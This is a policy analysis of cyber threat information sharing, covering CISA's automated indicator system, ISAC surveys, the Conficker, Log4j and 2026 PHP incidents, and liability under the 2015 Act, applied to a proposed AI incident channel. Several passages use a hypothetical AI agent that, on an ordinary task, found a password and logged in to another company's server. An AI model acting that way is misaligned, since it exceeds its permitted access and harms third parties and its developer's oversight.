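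1. An organisation joins. Federal agencies sign an agreement with one another, while companies and other outside members accept terms of use.
2. The organisation detects an attack and describes it in STIX, a standard format that machines can read. Its software sends the description to CISA using TAXII, a standard for exchanging such files.
3. CISA's software looks for personal information. If it finds any, a member of staff checks whether the information has to come out.
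4. CISA removes the sender's name and adds a score giving its own opinion of the indicator, so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones.
5. CISA puts the indicator into one or more of three collections. One is for federal agencies, one is open to all members, and one is for outside organisations that have signed a closer collaboration agreement.
6. Other members' software downloads the indicator and uses it to search their networks or block traffic.

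This can happen very quickly because nobody has to write or read a report. But Security Magazine, describing an early DHS audit, explained that the form's fixed fields could leave out how the attackers had exploited a weakness, so members sometimes turned to other systems.

AIS would suit some kinds of AI misuse. If a criminal gang is using several developers' models, the developers could use AIS to exchange the gang's internet addresses and the signatures of its malicious files. It would work badly for control incidents. In the case of the engineer whose agent logged in to another company's server, the server's address would fit the form, but the important part, that an agent with an ordinary task went looking for a password, would take a few paragraphs and probably a phone call to explain.

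### Participation and volume

Audits of AIS have focused mainly on how many participants it has and how many indicators are shared. The DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives both figures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Not given |
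| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

A 2024 inspector general audit, described in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, investigated the fall in AIS sharing after 2020. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants fell by more than half and the volume of shared data fell by 93%. One federal agency, which had been contributing about nine million items, accounted for most of the lost volume. It stopped because of security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS, but the auditors did not specify those concerns.

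The auditors blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting or keeping members. In May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS, and the auditors never learned why because they couldn't get interviews with its senior leaders. One major organisation discovered AIS through its own research and had to ask CISA to let it join. CISA had also planned an online marketplace to advertise the service, but it reorganised its offices and never launched one. CISA also couldn't say what AIS cost. It reported spending $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but gave no detailed breakdown.

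The recovery in 2024 was even more lopsided. A cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on data from its customers. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, or about 4.4 million items in each. These are very probably the same items counted twice, since the annual total adds up the three collections. Without this company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, up roughly 40% on the year before instead of nearly 900%. The collection for closer partners, which one might expect to hold the most useful material, shrank from about 13,800 items to about 6,200.

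### Why volume is a poor measure

A count of indicators gives the same weight to an address the attacker has abandoned as to one that would reveal a break-in at a power company. The count can also rise while recipients get less. In 2024, the AIS total rose almost tenfold, but the number of items the Justice Department received from it fell from 184,310 to 123,172, according to IC OIG. The Energy Department's intake rose by only about half.

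Higher volume hasn't meant better quality either. DHS OIG (2020) found that the quality of the information needed improving in 2017 and 2018, when participation and volume were growing. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in 2019 and 2020, although volume peaked at 12 million in 2020. According to the 2022 audit, as quoted by Inside Cybersecurity, the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats."

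Extra indicators can do harm. CISA officials said that some organisations have limited storage on the devices that monitor their networks, so they have to choose which indicators to load. Some also avoid data not sorted by sector, they said. The Energy Department reported that its industry partners were tired of receiving so many indicators.

Counting items can give a misleading picture of efficiency. By 2025, AIS cost about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in 2023 and 2024, the cost per item fell from about $11 to just over $1. Almost all of that drop came from one company joining, but an official could present it as a tenfold gain in efficiency.

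There is some evidence that members value AIS. The non-federal participants whom DHS OIG interviewed called it useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached responded, none of them federal. Those who didn't respond were probably less enthusiastic. Still, the responses show that AIS helps some companies.

AIS's design also seems to encourage free-riding, since everyone in a given collection gets the same free, anonymised feed. The models would predict that a few participants share a lot and many share nothing, which is roughly what happened. Free-riding is only part of the explanation, because some federal bodies told CISA they had nothing original to offer, and others didn't want to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders.

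An AI channel with five members would depend even more on each of them. If one developer sent most of the reports and then stopped after a dispute with the government, the channel could suddenly lose most of its information, as AIS did in 2022.

### Central and sector channels

The 14 agencies that GAO examined in 2023 shared information through 11 methods, including briefings, alerts, ISACs, working groups and incident reporting services. CISA and the FBI served all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, while the other 12 agencies each dealt mainly with their own. GAO doubted that this was the best mix. It suggested, for example, that warnings might arrive sooner if agencies put the resources split between central and sector channels into one type. It had no evidence about which type worked better, so it recommended that CISA compare the channels and consider closing some.

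CISA agreed to the recommendation but has not fully carried it out. By September 2025 it had given GAO notes and agendas from monthly classified briefings, and material on additional unclassified ones. GAO replied that CISA had not shown how these briefings compared with existing methods or affected them.

The same thing could easily happen with AI, where one incident may already involve several agencies. The law can also influence where companies send reports, regardless of how agencies' responsibilities are formally divided. Health officials told GAO that companies had a reason to send threat information to DHS instead of the agency that knew their sector, because the 2015 Act gave them extra liability protection for doing so. Anyone designing an AI channel should check that companies get the best legal protection by reporting to the office that can act on the report.

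### Measuring results

In 2004 a DHS official told GAO that the department was writing a plan with goals for its relationships with the ISACs and methods for measuring progress. In 2023 GAO reviewed eight information-sharing initiatives in a White House cybersecurity plan and found that none had a way to measure whether it had achieved its purpose.

The White House cyber office agreed with this finding but rejected the recommendation to choose some measures. It said the field had no validated outcome measures for information sharing and that developing them would probably take years of research. GAO thought an agency could start at once by counting the alerts it produced from incident reports, then asking users how the alerts had affected the security of their networks.

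The cyber office was right about the research. An attack that never happens leaves little trace, and companies that join sharing programmes probably have better security staff than those that don't, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit of sharing. GAO's suggestion would be useful even without solving this problem, because the agency would learn something important if most recipients said they never opened an alert or already knew what was in it. In December 2024 officials said they were working on outcome measures for the next version of the plan. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

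Without such measures, auditors assess compliance instead. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short review published two months before the 2015 Act was due to expire, concluded that the Act had contributed positively to sharing. It drew on earlier audits, which found that agencies had written the required policies, removed personal information and built new tools. This is good evidence that the Act made sharing easier, but not that anyone suffered fewer attacks. The review also lists long-standing barriers to sharing.

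The joint report of December 2025 is similar. The inspectors general found the agencies' policies sufficient and their classification decisions correct, and made no recommendations. They relied heavily on interviews with officials and on small samples. DHS OIG checked 17 unclassified items from each year and found that CISA had classified them all properly. Even if the auditors had picked the items at random, 17 correct out of 17 would be compatible with an error rate as high as 16%.

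One of their findings bears on liability. Justice Department officials said that some companies fear that cooperating with law enforcement will bring trouble from regulators or harm their business, and CyberScoop found the same worry in the previous joint report. But senior prosecutors who review computer intrusion cases generally couldn't recall one in which information shared under the Act had served as evidence. The department doesn't count such cases, so this rests on the prosecutors' memory. It is mildly reassuring about criminal cases but doesn't cover civil lawsuits, which are probably the larger worry for an AI developer. An indicator is also far less incriminating than a developer's account of why its own model misbehaved.

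Because an AI channel would be small, it could collect better evidence than these programmes have. After each warning, the coordinator could call every developer and ask when the warning arrived, whether they already knew about the threat and what they changed in response. The answers would show whether anyone had used the warning to try to prevent an attack, but wouldn't prove that the channel had prevented one.

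### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 so that government and companies could plan and carry out cyber defence together. It has since run exercises on AI incidents. It relies on personal relationships far more than Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) does, so it is a closer model for an AI channel.

There is much less evidence about how well the Collaborative works. GAO's example of its work dates from December 2021, when attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software. The Collaborative's federal members gathered indicators from infrastructure companies and passed them on. Such a body should do this in a crisis, but GAO did not assess how well the Collaborative did it or estimate how much damage the effort prevented.

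The Record recounts that several participants complained anonymously to Politico that a major CISA partnership, evidently the Collaborative, was mismanaged, slow to act on tips and short of technical experts. A few anonymous complaints can't show how common these problems were. An advisory committee called for changes in June 2024. Slowness would be especially damaging in an AI channel, because a developer that reports a loose agent and hears nothing for a week probably won't report the next one.

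### CISA's capacity

In both 2020 and 2022 the DHS inspector general recommended that CISA hire the staff it needed to improve AIS. In 2025 the agency lost about a third of its workforce. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, also lost part of its federal funding in March 2025, and CISA's funding agreement with the non-profit organisation that runs it ended on September 30. The centre then began charging for membership. Fees are likely to drive away the smallest governments first, which can least afford their own security staff.

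Auditors have not yet shown how the cuts affected sharing, because the latest joint report covers only the period up to the end of 2024. The future of AIS is also uncertain. Officials told DHS OIG that if the 2015 Act expired, they would expect fewer indicators and would have to consider whether to take money from other priorities to keep AIS running. CISA said it had no immediate plans to close AIS and promised to evaluate the system's costs and benefits by June 2026.

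AI developers could pay for their own side of a channel without much difficulty, but they can't supply the officials who answer the phone, understand a report about a misbehaving model and have the authority to warn others. CISA would need staff for this work, and it has fewer to spare than when its auditors last told it to hire more.

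## Surveys, interviews and crisis reviews: what trust consisted of

Nearly everyone GAO interviewed in 2023 said that strong relationships help, but "relationship" could mean a weekly lunch or a name in an address book, which is too vague to guide anyone setting up a channel. Researchers have asked security managers what makes them share information, and reviewers have studied a few emergencies in which many organisations had to cooperate quickly. Nearly all of this work comes from ordinary cybersecurity, although AI companies played a large part in the most recent emergency.

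### The Swiss survey

*To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the members of MELANI-net, Switzerland's national ISAC. Its 424 members were all senior managers in charge of cybersecurity at infrastructure companies or public bodies, and all had passed a government background check. Swiss law didn't require them to share anything.

Members shared the details of threats in person. One member would post a notice about a threat on an internal message board, and another would reply with a short comment. If the two wanted to discuss it further, they met, perhaps over lunch or at a small industry conference. The officials who ran the centre neither forced nor encouraged members to do this.

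The researchers put an anonymous questionnaire online in October 2017, and 262 members (62%) responded. To measure sharing, they asked members to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they frequently shared their knowledge and experience. They also asked how often members commented when someone else shared something.

Respondents gave the usefulness of sharing an average score of 4.1 out of 5, but their average score for how often they shared was only 2.7. Their average answer about commenting fell between "rarely" (less than 10% of the times they could have) and "occasionally" (about 30%). A campaign to persuade security managers that sharing is valuable would probably achieve little, because they already believe it.

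Mermoud and colleagues then tested which beliefs went with more sharing once they had accounted for the others.

| What the respondent believed | Shared own information | Commented on others' information |
|---|---|---|
| Others will help me if I share | More | More |
| Sharing takes a lot of time and effort | Less | Less |
| My colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful | More | No clear link |
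| Sharing will bring me money or job security | More | No clear link |
| Sharing reduces security risks | No clear link | More |
| Sharing will raise my standing among members | No clear link | No clear link |

The third row shows what the study calls trust. Respondents rated whether a colleague's security knowledge was reliable, effective, useful and likely to reduce the risk of a breach. A fifth statement said that colleagues would not take advantage of what a member told them, but the researchers dropped it because the answers didn't fit statistically with the other four. The result therefore concerns people's confidence in the information they receive and gives little evidence of whether they expect those they share information with to behave well. The two can differ sharply between AI developers, since an engineer may think a rival's staff are excellent and for that reason hesitate to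 tell them about a weakness.

Trust in this sense didn't replace reciprocity. Among respondents who trusted their colleagues' knowledge, the hope of money or job security mattered less, but there was no sign that the hope of getting help mattered less. This fits the economic models, in which members share because they expect something back.

None of the links is strong. Managers one standard deviation above average on trust shared about 0.16 points more on the five-point scale. The equivalent differences were about 0.13 points more for expecting help and 0.15 points less for finding sharing laborious. Effort had a particularly clear link with commenting, which is worrying because the meetings started with comments. Mermoud and colleagues suggest that rules about labelling and storing information may be one source of the effort, though they didn't test this. An AI channel will need such rules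 for information about stolen weights and dangerous capabilities. It would be sensible to let an engineer make first contact with a two-line message that contains no secrets, and deal with the handling rules afterwards.

Long-standing members didn't clearly share more than new ones after the researchers accounted for members' beliefs, although the result only narrowly missed statistical significance. So keeping a channel open for years may not by itself produce much sharing. But length of membership is a crude measure of how well members know each other, since someone can belong to an organisation for years without meeting many of the others.

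Only 188 people, or 44% of the membership, answered enough of the survey's questions to enter the main analysis, and people who finish a long questionnaire about sharing are probably keener on sharing than those who don't. The researchers collected all the answers within a few weeks, so they can't tell whether people share because they expect help or expect help because they have shared. The answers about sharing are the members' own estimates. The message board would have given a better record of who commented, but nobody could match it to anonymous replies. An earlier paper by the same team, *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, uses the same 262 respondents, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

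### Small groups and onward sharing

Everyone in the Swiss survey had already joined a sharing centre. McAfee Labs, the research arm of a security company, surveyed 500 security professionals from many industries. FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data* reports that only 42% took an active part in sharing threat information, and more than a third were hesitant to share even if they got something in return. Reciprocity may therefore do more to keep existing members active than to recruit new ones.

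Practitioners also seem to prefer small, private settings. Pulsedive, a threat intelligence company, surveyed people in the field about how they exchange information. One-to-one messages and small trust groups came far ahead of every other method on participation, perceived quality and results. Respondents judged the results themselves, and the survey probably attracted people who like networking. But the preference fits what the Swiss managers did: they noticed each other on a message board and then talked elsewhere.

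The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reached a similar view in *Information Sharing and Analysis Centres* (2018), which drew on interviews and published documents. It distinguished between national, sector-based and international centres. Its interviewees considered trust very important and said it came from regular in-person meetings among people who knew each other. These are also stated opinions, from people who had chosen to take part in such centres.

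A channel for five AI developers could easily be this small at first. It would grow once each developer added a lawyer and a deputy, several agencies sent officials, and cloud providers and open-weight developers asked to join. To keep the benefits of a small group, a few named people could handle urgent reports, and a larger group could receive the lessons later.

People also want to control where their information goes next. Members of the Swiss centre could choose which other members saw what they shared. In the British energy industry, cooperation has been held back because companies could not control who received which information. In *Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2019), a study of perceived benefits and barriers, Zibak and Simpson identified lack of trust, incompatible systems and weak incentives as lasting obstacles. Perceptions matter because people act on them, but a fear that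 stops a company from sharing may still be exaggerated.

*Sharing Is Caring* tests one such fear, about confidentiality, using about a million items that organisations exchanged on MISP, a popular open platform, between 2014 and 2022. It concludes that confidentiality is a weaker objection than people presume, because simple cleaning of the data or a better-designed platform could deal with much of the risk. The evidence comes from actual sharing, but it covers only what organisations were willing to send, so the most sensitive reports may be missing. An attacker's internet address is also much easier to clean of confidential details than an account of how an AI agent got around its developer's safeguards, because the safeguards are the subject of the report.

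### Police, spies and civilian agencies

A company that reports a break-in to the police may find itself in the middle of a criminal investigation, and if it reports to its regulator, it may be investigated itself. An intelligence agency that learns about a flaw in widely used software may want to keep the flaw secret in order to exploit it. *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (Morgus, Skierka, Hohmann and Maurer, 2015) recommended that a national CERT should neither belong nor report to a police or intelligence agency.

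The argument is plausible, and it fits the fear of regulators that Justice Department officials described to auditors. But it rests on practitioners' views and reasoning about incentives, not on a count of the reports a CERT loses by being housed in the wrong agency. Britain's transfer of its national CERT in 2016 from the Cabinet Office to a new centre within GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, could have provided a test, but the new centre also had more staff and far more publicity, so a change in the number of reports would be hard to interpret.

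Some sharing bodies with intelligence or police connections do attract members. When Mermoud and colleagues conducted their survey, a federal IT office and the Federal Intelligence Service jointly ran the Swiss centre. In the Netherlands, police and intelligence staff attend ISAC meetings alongside companies. So an intelligence connection doesn't make sharing impossible, at least in countries where companies trust the authorities. But a survey of members can't show how many companies stayed away because of that connection.

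The question matters for the American AI channel because the official in charge of designing it works at the Department of War. A developer that sells models to the department might worry more about losing a contract than about prosecution. Having a civilian agency receive the reports would help only if there were limits on what it could pass on to the department.

### Conficker, 2008 to 2009

Surveys can't show which relationships hold up in an emergency. The Conficker worm, which infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, is an early, well-documented test. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of these addresses to send commands to the whole network. Researchers worked out how the worm chose the addresses and began registering them first.

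Many of these researchers already knew each other from private mailing lists. They soon formed the Conficker Working Group with Microsoft, the companies that run internet domains, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. The group's existing contacts became vital in March 2009, when a new version of the worm appeared. From April 1 it would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than a month to persuade the people who ran those domains to block the addresses. ICANN already knew whom to call, whereas a group without those contacts would probably have spent much of the month finding the right people.

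A 2011 lessons-learned report, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with the group's members. They thought their main success was keeping the malware's creators from taking control of the network of infected computers. They thought their main failure was not cleaning those computers, millions of which stayed infected. They also saw little participation by the US government, and one member described its involvement as zero.

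The Conficker group succeeded in blocking addresses because its members included the people who could do it. It failed to clean the infected computers because that required the cooperation of millions of owners whom no mailing list could reach. In an AI emergency, developers could similarly close accounts and warn each other without much official help, but they couldn't arrest a thief or warn every hospital in the country. A channel without government would therefore fail roughly where the Conficker group did, when the response depended on people outside it.

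The members were judging their own work, and it is hard to know how much harm they prevented. Conficker's creators never used the network for the enormous attack that many people feared. The group's efforts may have stopped them, but publicity may have scared them off, or they may never have planned such an attack. No similar worm spread at the same time without a working group to oppose it, so there is no case for comparison.

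### Log4j, 2021

Log4j is free software that records what other programs do, and companies had built it into a huge number of products. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, privately told Log4j's volunteer maintainers about a flaw that let attackers take over servers. The maintainers belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, which had an established procedure for such reports. They were still preparing the fix when details became public on December 9, and they released it the next day.

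The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government had set up to investigate major incidents, published its review of Log4j in July 2022. It credited governments and companies with sharing information and advice quickly once the flaw was public. They did this partly through CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, then four months old. But quick warnings were of limited use to organisations that didn't know which of their systems contained Log4j. One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

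It knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw. This is only partly reassuring, because many victims had no duty to report an attack and no authority had a full picture of how often attackers had succeeded.

Chinese rules required companies to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not reported this one promptly. Alibaba's engineer had told the people who could fix it, which was the right thing to do from everyone else's point of view. An AI developer with staff in several countries could face the same conflict if one government demanded first notice of a dangerous capability and another had classified it.

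The board consulted about 80 organisations and individuals, so its evidence was much broader than that of the Conficker report. But its members included officials from CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency and executives from Google and Microsoft, all of which had taken part in the response. Such people know what happened and can get others to talk to them, but they were likely to be fairly gentle about their own organisations' delays.

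### The PHP emergency, October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Of the three cases, this one is closest to an AI channel because AI companies helped find the flaws and outsiders could use AI models to find them again.

Several relationships existed before the emergency. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the foundation had created a security team in May. One new colleague joined in July to help handle reports, and another in September to work on making PHP harder to attack. The foundation had also worked with a charitable programme to scan PHP using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and had enrolled PHP in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. The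 security firm Calif began an audit under that programme on July 30. On August 11, Calif reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz, another security company, reported it on August 24.

The first signs of that problem had appeared in 2024, after an outside audit. The security team considered several fixes, each with serious drawbacks, and couldn't choose between them. It made decisions by consensus, so work stopped and restarted for months. After the reports of August 2026, a fix became the top priority and took 71 days to reach the public.

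The newer relationships and extra staff probably helped, and the PHP Foundation says it could not have put several people on the problem full time without its funding. But a demonstrated attack is much more persuasive than a theoretical one, so the team might have moved quickly in 2026 without the new staff, and might have stalled in 2024 even with them. The 2024 delay also shows that a report can reach the right people and still achieve nothing if they have no way to settle a disagreement.

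Bad reports were taking up a lot of the PHP security team's time. Since July 1 it had published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI tools helped sort the reports, but a person made every decision. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. In August the PHP Foundation had advised maintainers of other PHP projects to answer every report quickly, even if they had nothing substantial to say yet. Its *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends promising two weeks and meeting that deadline rather than promising tomorrow and missing it. An AI coordinator could adopt this rule with almost no effort, and it would give people who submit reports some evidence that reporting is useful, which was associated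 with more sharing in Switzerland.

### How the PHP secret got out

The maintainers had planned to publish the flaws and fixes together on October 22, The Hacker News reported. Nearly 100 software vendors were preparing fixed versions in secret under an embargo, an agreement not to publish early, but the plan failed over five days.

| Time (UTC where given) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 16 | A researcher tells Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of software, that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night |
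| October 17 | Chainguard receives the full details. Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers start to circulate online. The maintainers bring the release forward to October 21 |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed versions |
| October 21, 14:00 | Scheduled time of the coordinated release |

Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user who broke the embargo was unaware of any restrictions. An embargo binds only people who know about it, and with nearly 100 vendors involved and several people at each, it isn't surprising that some information reached someone who didn't.

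Chainguard's first hint seems to have come through the kind of personal contact that makes sharing work. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company then found the flaw in one night with its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. A remark that something was coming used to reveal very little, but it can now be enough for a competent team to find the flaw itself. The Traffic Light Protocol restricts what recipients may pass on, but members of an AI channel would also have to keep the existence of a warning secret.

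*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes a dispute between Lorenc and the PHP Foundation over whether Chainguard should have published early. Lorenc says that several vendors had confirmed attacks by the night of October 20, that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case, and that he notified the group immediately. Nils Adermann, a foundation board member, replies that the vendors had seen only people probing for the flaw, and that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Neither says exactly whom Chainguard told or when.

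Barnes sides with the foundation, arguing that if probing were enough to end an embargo, none could survive, because someone is always probing. This seems right as a general rule. Chainguard gained about six hours for its users, but other vendors had to hurry, and attackers could compare its new version with the old one to see what had changed. Lorenc's best point is that the flaw was so easy to find that attackers might already have had it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the public leak. It doesn't show that any of them worked, and the PHP security team, which is separate from the foundation, had found no working attack by the time of the release.

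The vendors needed to agree before the emergency began on who could end the embargo and on what evidence. The members of an AI channel could settle this in a page. They might require a confirmed successful attack, let the coordinator decide, and give any member who disagrees an hour to make its case on a call. A determined member could still publish, but it could no longer claim to have followed the rules.

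### What governments did about PHP

The public record suggests that at least some government bodies had no more information than the public. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the team that protects EU institutions, is timestamped the evening of October 20. It gave no technical details and cited only a notice from the PHP project and two public social media posts. CERT-EU told organisations to prepare to install the fixes and to consider disconnecting websites they couldn't fix at once. It may have known more from a confidential warning, which it couldn't have cited.

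*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. Many operators spent that day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Log4j had caused the same trouble five years earlier. A government that knew about the flaws in September could have told its departments to list their PHP servers as a routine exercise, without giving a reason. But every agency that knows about the flaws adds more people who might reveal them, and a sudden official interest in PHP would itself have been a hint.

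The outcome was much better than many people had feared. Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on a large scale shortly after the fixes came out, but nine days after the release Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Months of preparation deserve some of the credit, because they gave operators fixes to install within a day of the leak. Alarm over the leak may also have led people to install them faster. The main accounts so far come from the foundation, Chainguard and reporters who spoke to them within days, and nobody has yet published an independent review.

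## The legal record: liability protection and its gaps

Even when engineers trust each other, their companies' lawyers may limit what they can send. The main American law on this kind of sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects firms that share cyber threat information. Congress wrote it with computer networks in mind, and how much protection a firm gets depends on what it sends, to whom and by what route.

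### How a candid report can hurt its sender

Suppose the engineer whose agent escaped reports that it found a password in a shared folder and used it to log in to another company's server. The engineer also admits that the team had known for a month that the test environment was connected to the internet. Other developers could learn from both facts, but the second would also help anyone who sued.

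The other company could sue over the break-in and use the admission as evidence of negligence. Its customers could sue separately over the report if the attached logs contained their data. A regulator could investigate, and a prosecutor could ask whether anyone had broken the federal computer crime law, although criminal intent would be hard to prove when nobody told the agent to log in. If the report went to a government agency, a journalist or a rival could request it under the Freedom of Information Act or a state public-records law. If it went to other developers, somebody might bring an antitrust claim alleging collusion.

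Reporting an incident can also cause a company to lose its legal privilege. Companies often have lawyers direct incident investigations so that they can withhold the findings from opponents in court, and they may lose that right if they show the findings to outsiders. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach. The bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants, though the court ruled against it mainly because it would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

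Staying silent about an incident can also carry legal risk. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a 2016 breach.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act protects two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and measures for defending against threats. Its text in the U.S. Code partly addresses each danger to a company that shares either.

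| Danger | Protection for shared indicators | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil suits | Courts must dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing them | Suits over the incident itself can go ahead |
| Regulators | Governments may not use them to regulate or punish lawful activities | They may inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Prosecutors | Federal agencies may use them only for listed purposes | The list includes prosecuting computer crime, fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets |
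| Public-records requests | Federal and state disclosure laws don't apply | The rest of a report gets no exemption from the Act |
| Lost privilege | Giving them to the federal government waives no privilege or trade secret protection | The clause doesn't mention giving them to a competitor |
| Antitrust claims | Companies may exchange them and help each other against threats | Price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of competitive plans remain illegal |

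The protection against civil suits is narrow. The U.S. Code bars suits against a company "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator. This would stop the claim by customers whose data appeared in the logs, if the developer had followed the Act's rules on personal information. It wouldn't stop the other company from suing over the break-in, and the Act has no general ban on using a shared indicator as evidence in such a suit. Congress went further in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which prevents plaintiffs from obtaining or using a report made under that law, though they can still demand the company's ordinary logs and emails.

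A company that shares cyber threat indicators with the federal government also has to use the right route to be immune from suits. Under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), it must normally send the indicator to DHS through an automated feed, a web form or an email to CISA. There are exceptions for a company discussing an indicator it has already shared and for a regulated company discussing a threat with its federal regulator. The second exception helps AI developers little, since no federal agency regulates them as AI developers. An engineer with an urgent problem would therefore be safer sending CISA a short email before calling.

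If the engineer sends the indicator to another agency first, the developer gets no immunity from suits, even if that agency immediately forwards it to DHS. The exemptions from antitrust and public-records law still apply. The Act lets the president designate a second agency to run an equivalent route, but not the Department of Defense or the National Security Agency. The official designing the American AI channel works at the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. If developers report there first, they will lose immunity from suits, the Act's strongest protection. The president could designate the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

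A company must also remove from a report any personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. Under the guidance, a whole hard drive or network logs sent in bulk may fall outside the Act because much of their content is unrelated to a threat. An AI agent's full transcript raises the same problem. Somebody would have to pick out the protected parts, which takes time the engineer may not have. The Act also does not override contracts, so a developer that has promised a business customer confidentiality may still be in breach if it reports what happened on that customer's account.

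Two further clauses limit what a channel can do about secrecy and free-riding. The Act gives no immunity to anyone who mishandles classified information. It also does not authorize agencies to withhold indicators from a company because it has sent none, or to make a federal contract depend on sending them. In economic models, rewarding contributors with government intelligence encourages reporting, but an agency would need authority from another law to do this with cyber threat indicators.

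### Four invented AI reports

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" things including the probing of a system for weaknesses, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident has caused or could cause. It also covers information about any other attribute of a "cybersecurity threat", which means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the system or its data.

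The definition doesn't exclude AI, but every part of it concerns the security of computers and data, and an AI model can cause serious harm without breaking into anything. There is also no official interpretation of how it applies to AI. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that DHS updated its guidance in November 2025 without mentioning AI. The classifications below are therefore judgments based on the definition's text, and a court could disagree with them.

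| Report | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse campaign | Attack code, addresses and phishing methods | Evidence that ties several accounts to one gang | Fraud or propaganda that involves no hacking |
| Stolen weights | How the thieves got in and what they took | What the stolen model can do | A rival's breach of a consumer licence and nothing more |
| Dangerous test result | A specific software flaw that the model found | The model's general skill at finding flaws | Its skill at designing pathogens |
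| Agent's uninstructed action | The login, the exposed password and the security hole | Why the agent went looking for a password | A false tip to the police |

In the misuse report, a developer has caught a gang using its model to write ransomware and break into hospitals. The gang's code and addresses are much like the information companies already exchange about other attackers. But if the gang also used the model to write letters for an investment fraud, those letters would not be indicators, because they deceive people without attacking their computers. The report could then be only partly protected, and the developer's lawyer would have to work out which parts were covered.

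The theft of model weights fits the Act best. The weights are information on a system, the thief takes them without permission, and the definition of an indicator expressly includes a description of stolen information. The guidance gives the example of an engineering company that describes the types of files stolen from it to warn others with similar files. What the thief could do with the model may count as the "potential harm" of the theft, but a long assessment of the model's abilities could go beyond what is "necessary" to describe that harm.

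Distillation is much harder to classify. A rival that trains on a model's answers may have an ordinary account and pay for every query. The Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer agreement. If the rival signed a business contract or used thousands of fake accounts, a lawyer could argue either way. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of unusual query patterns and other signs of distillation.

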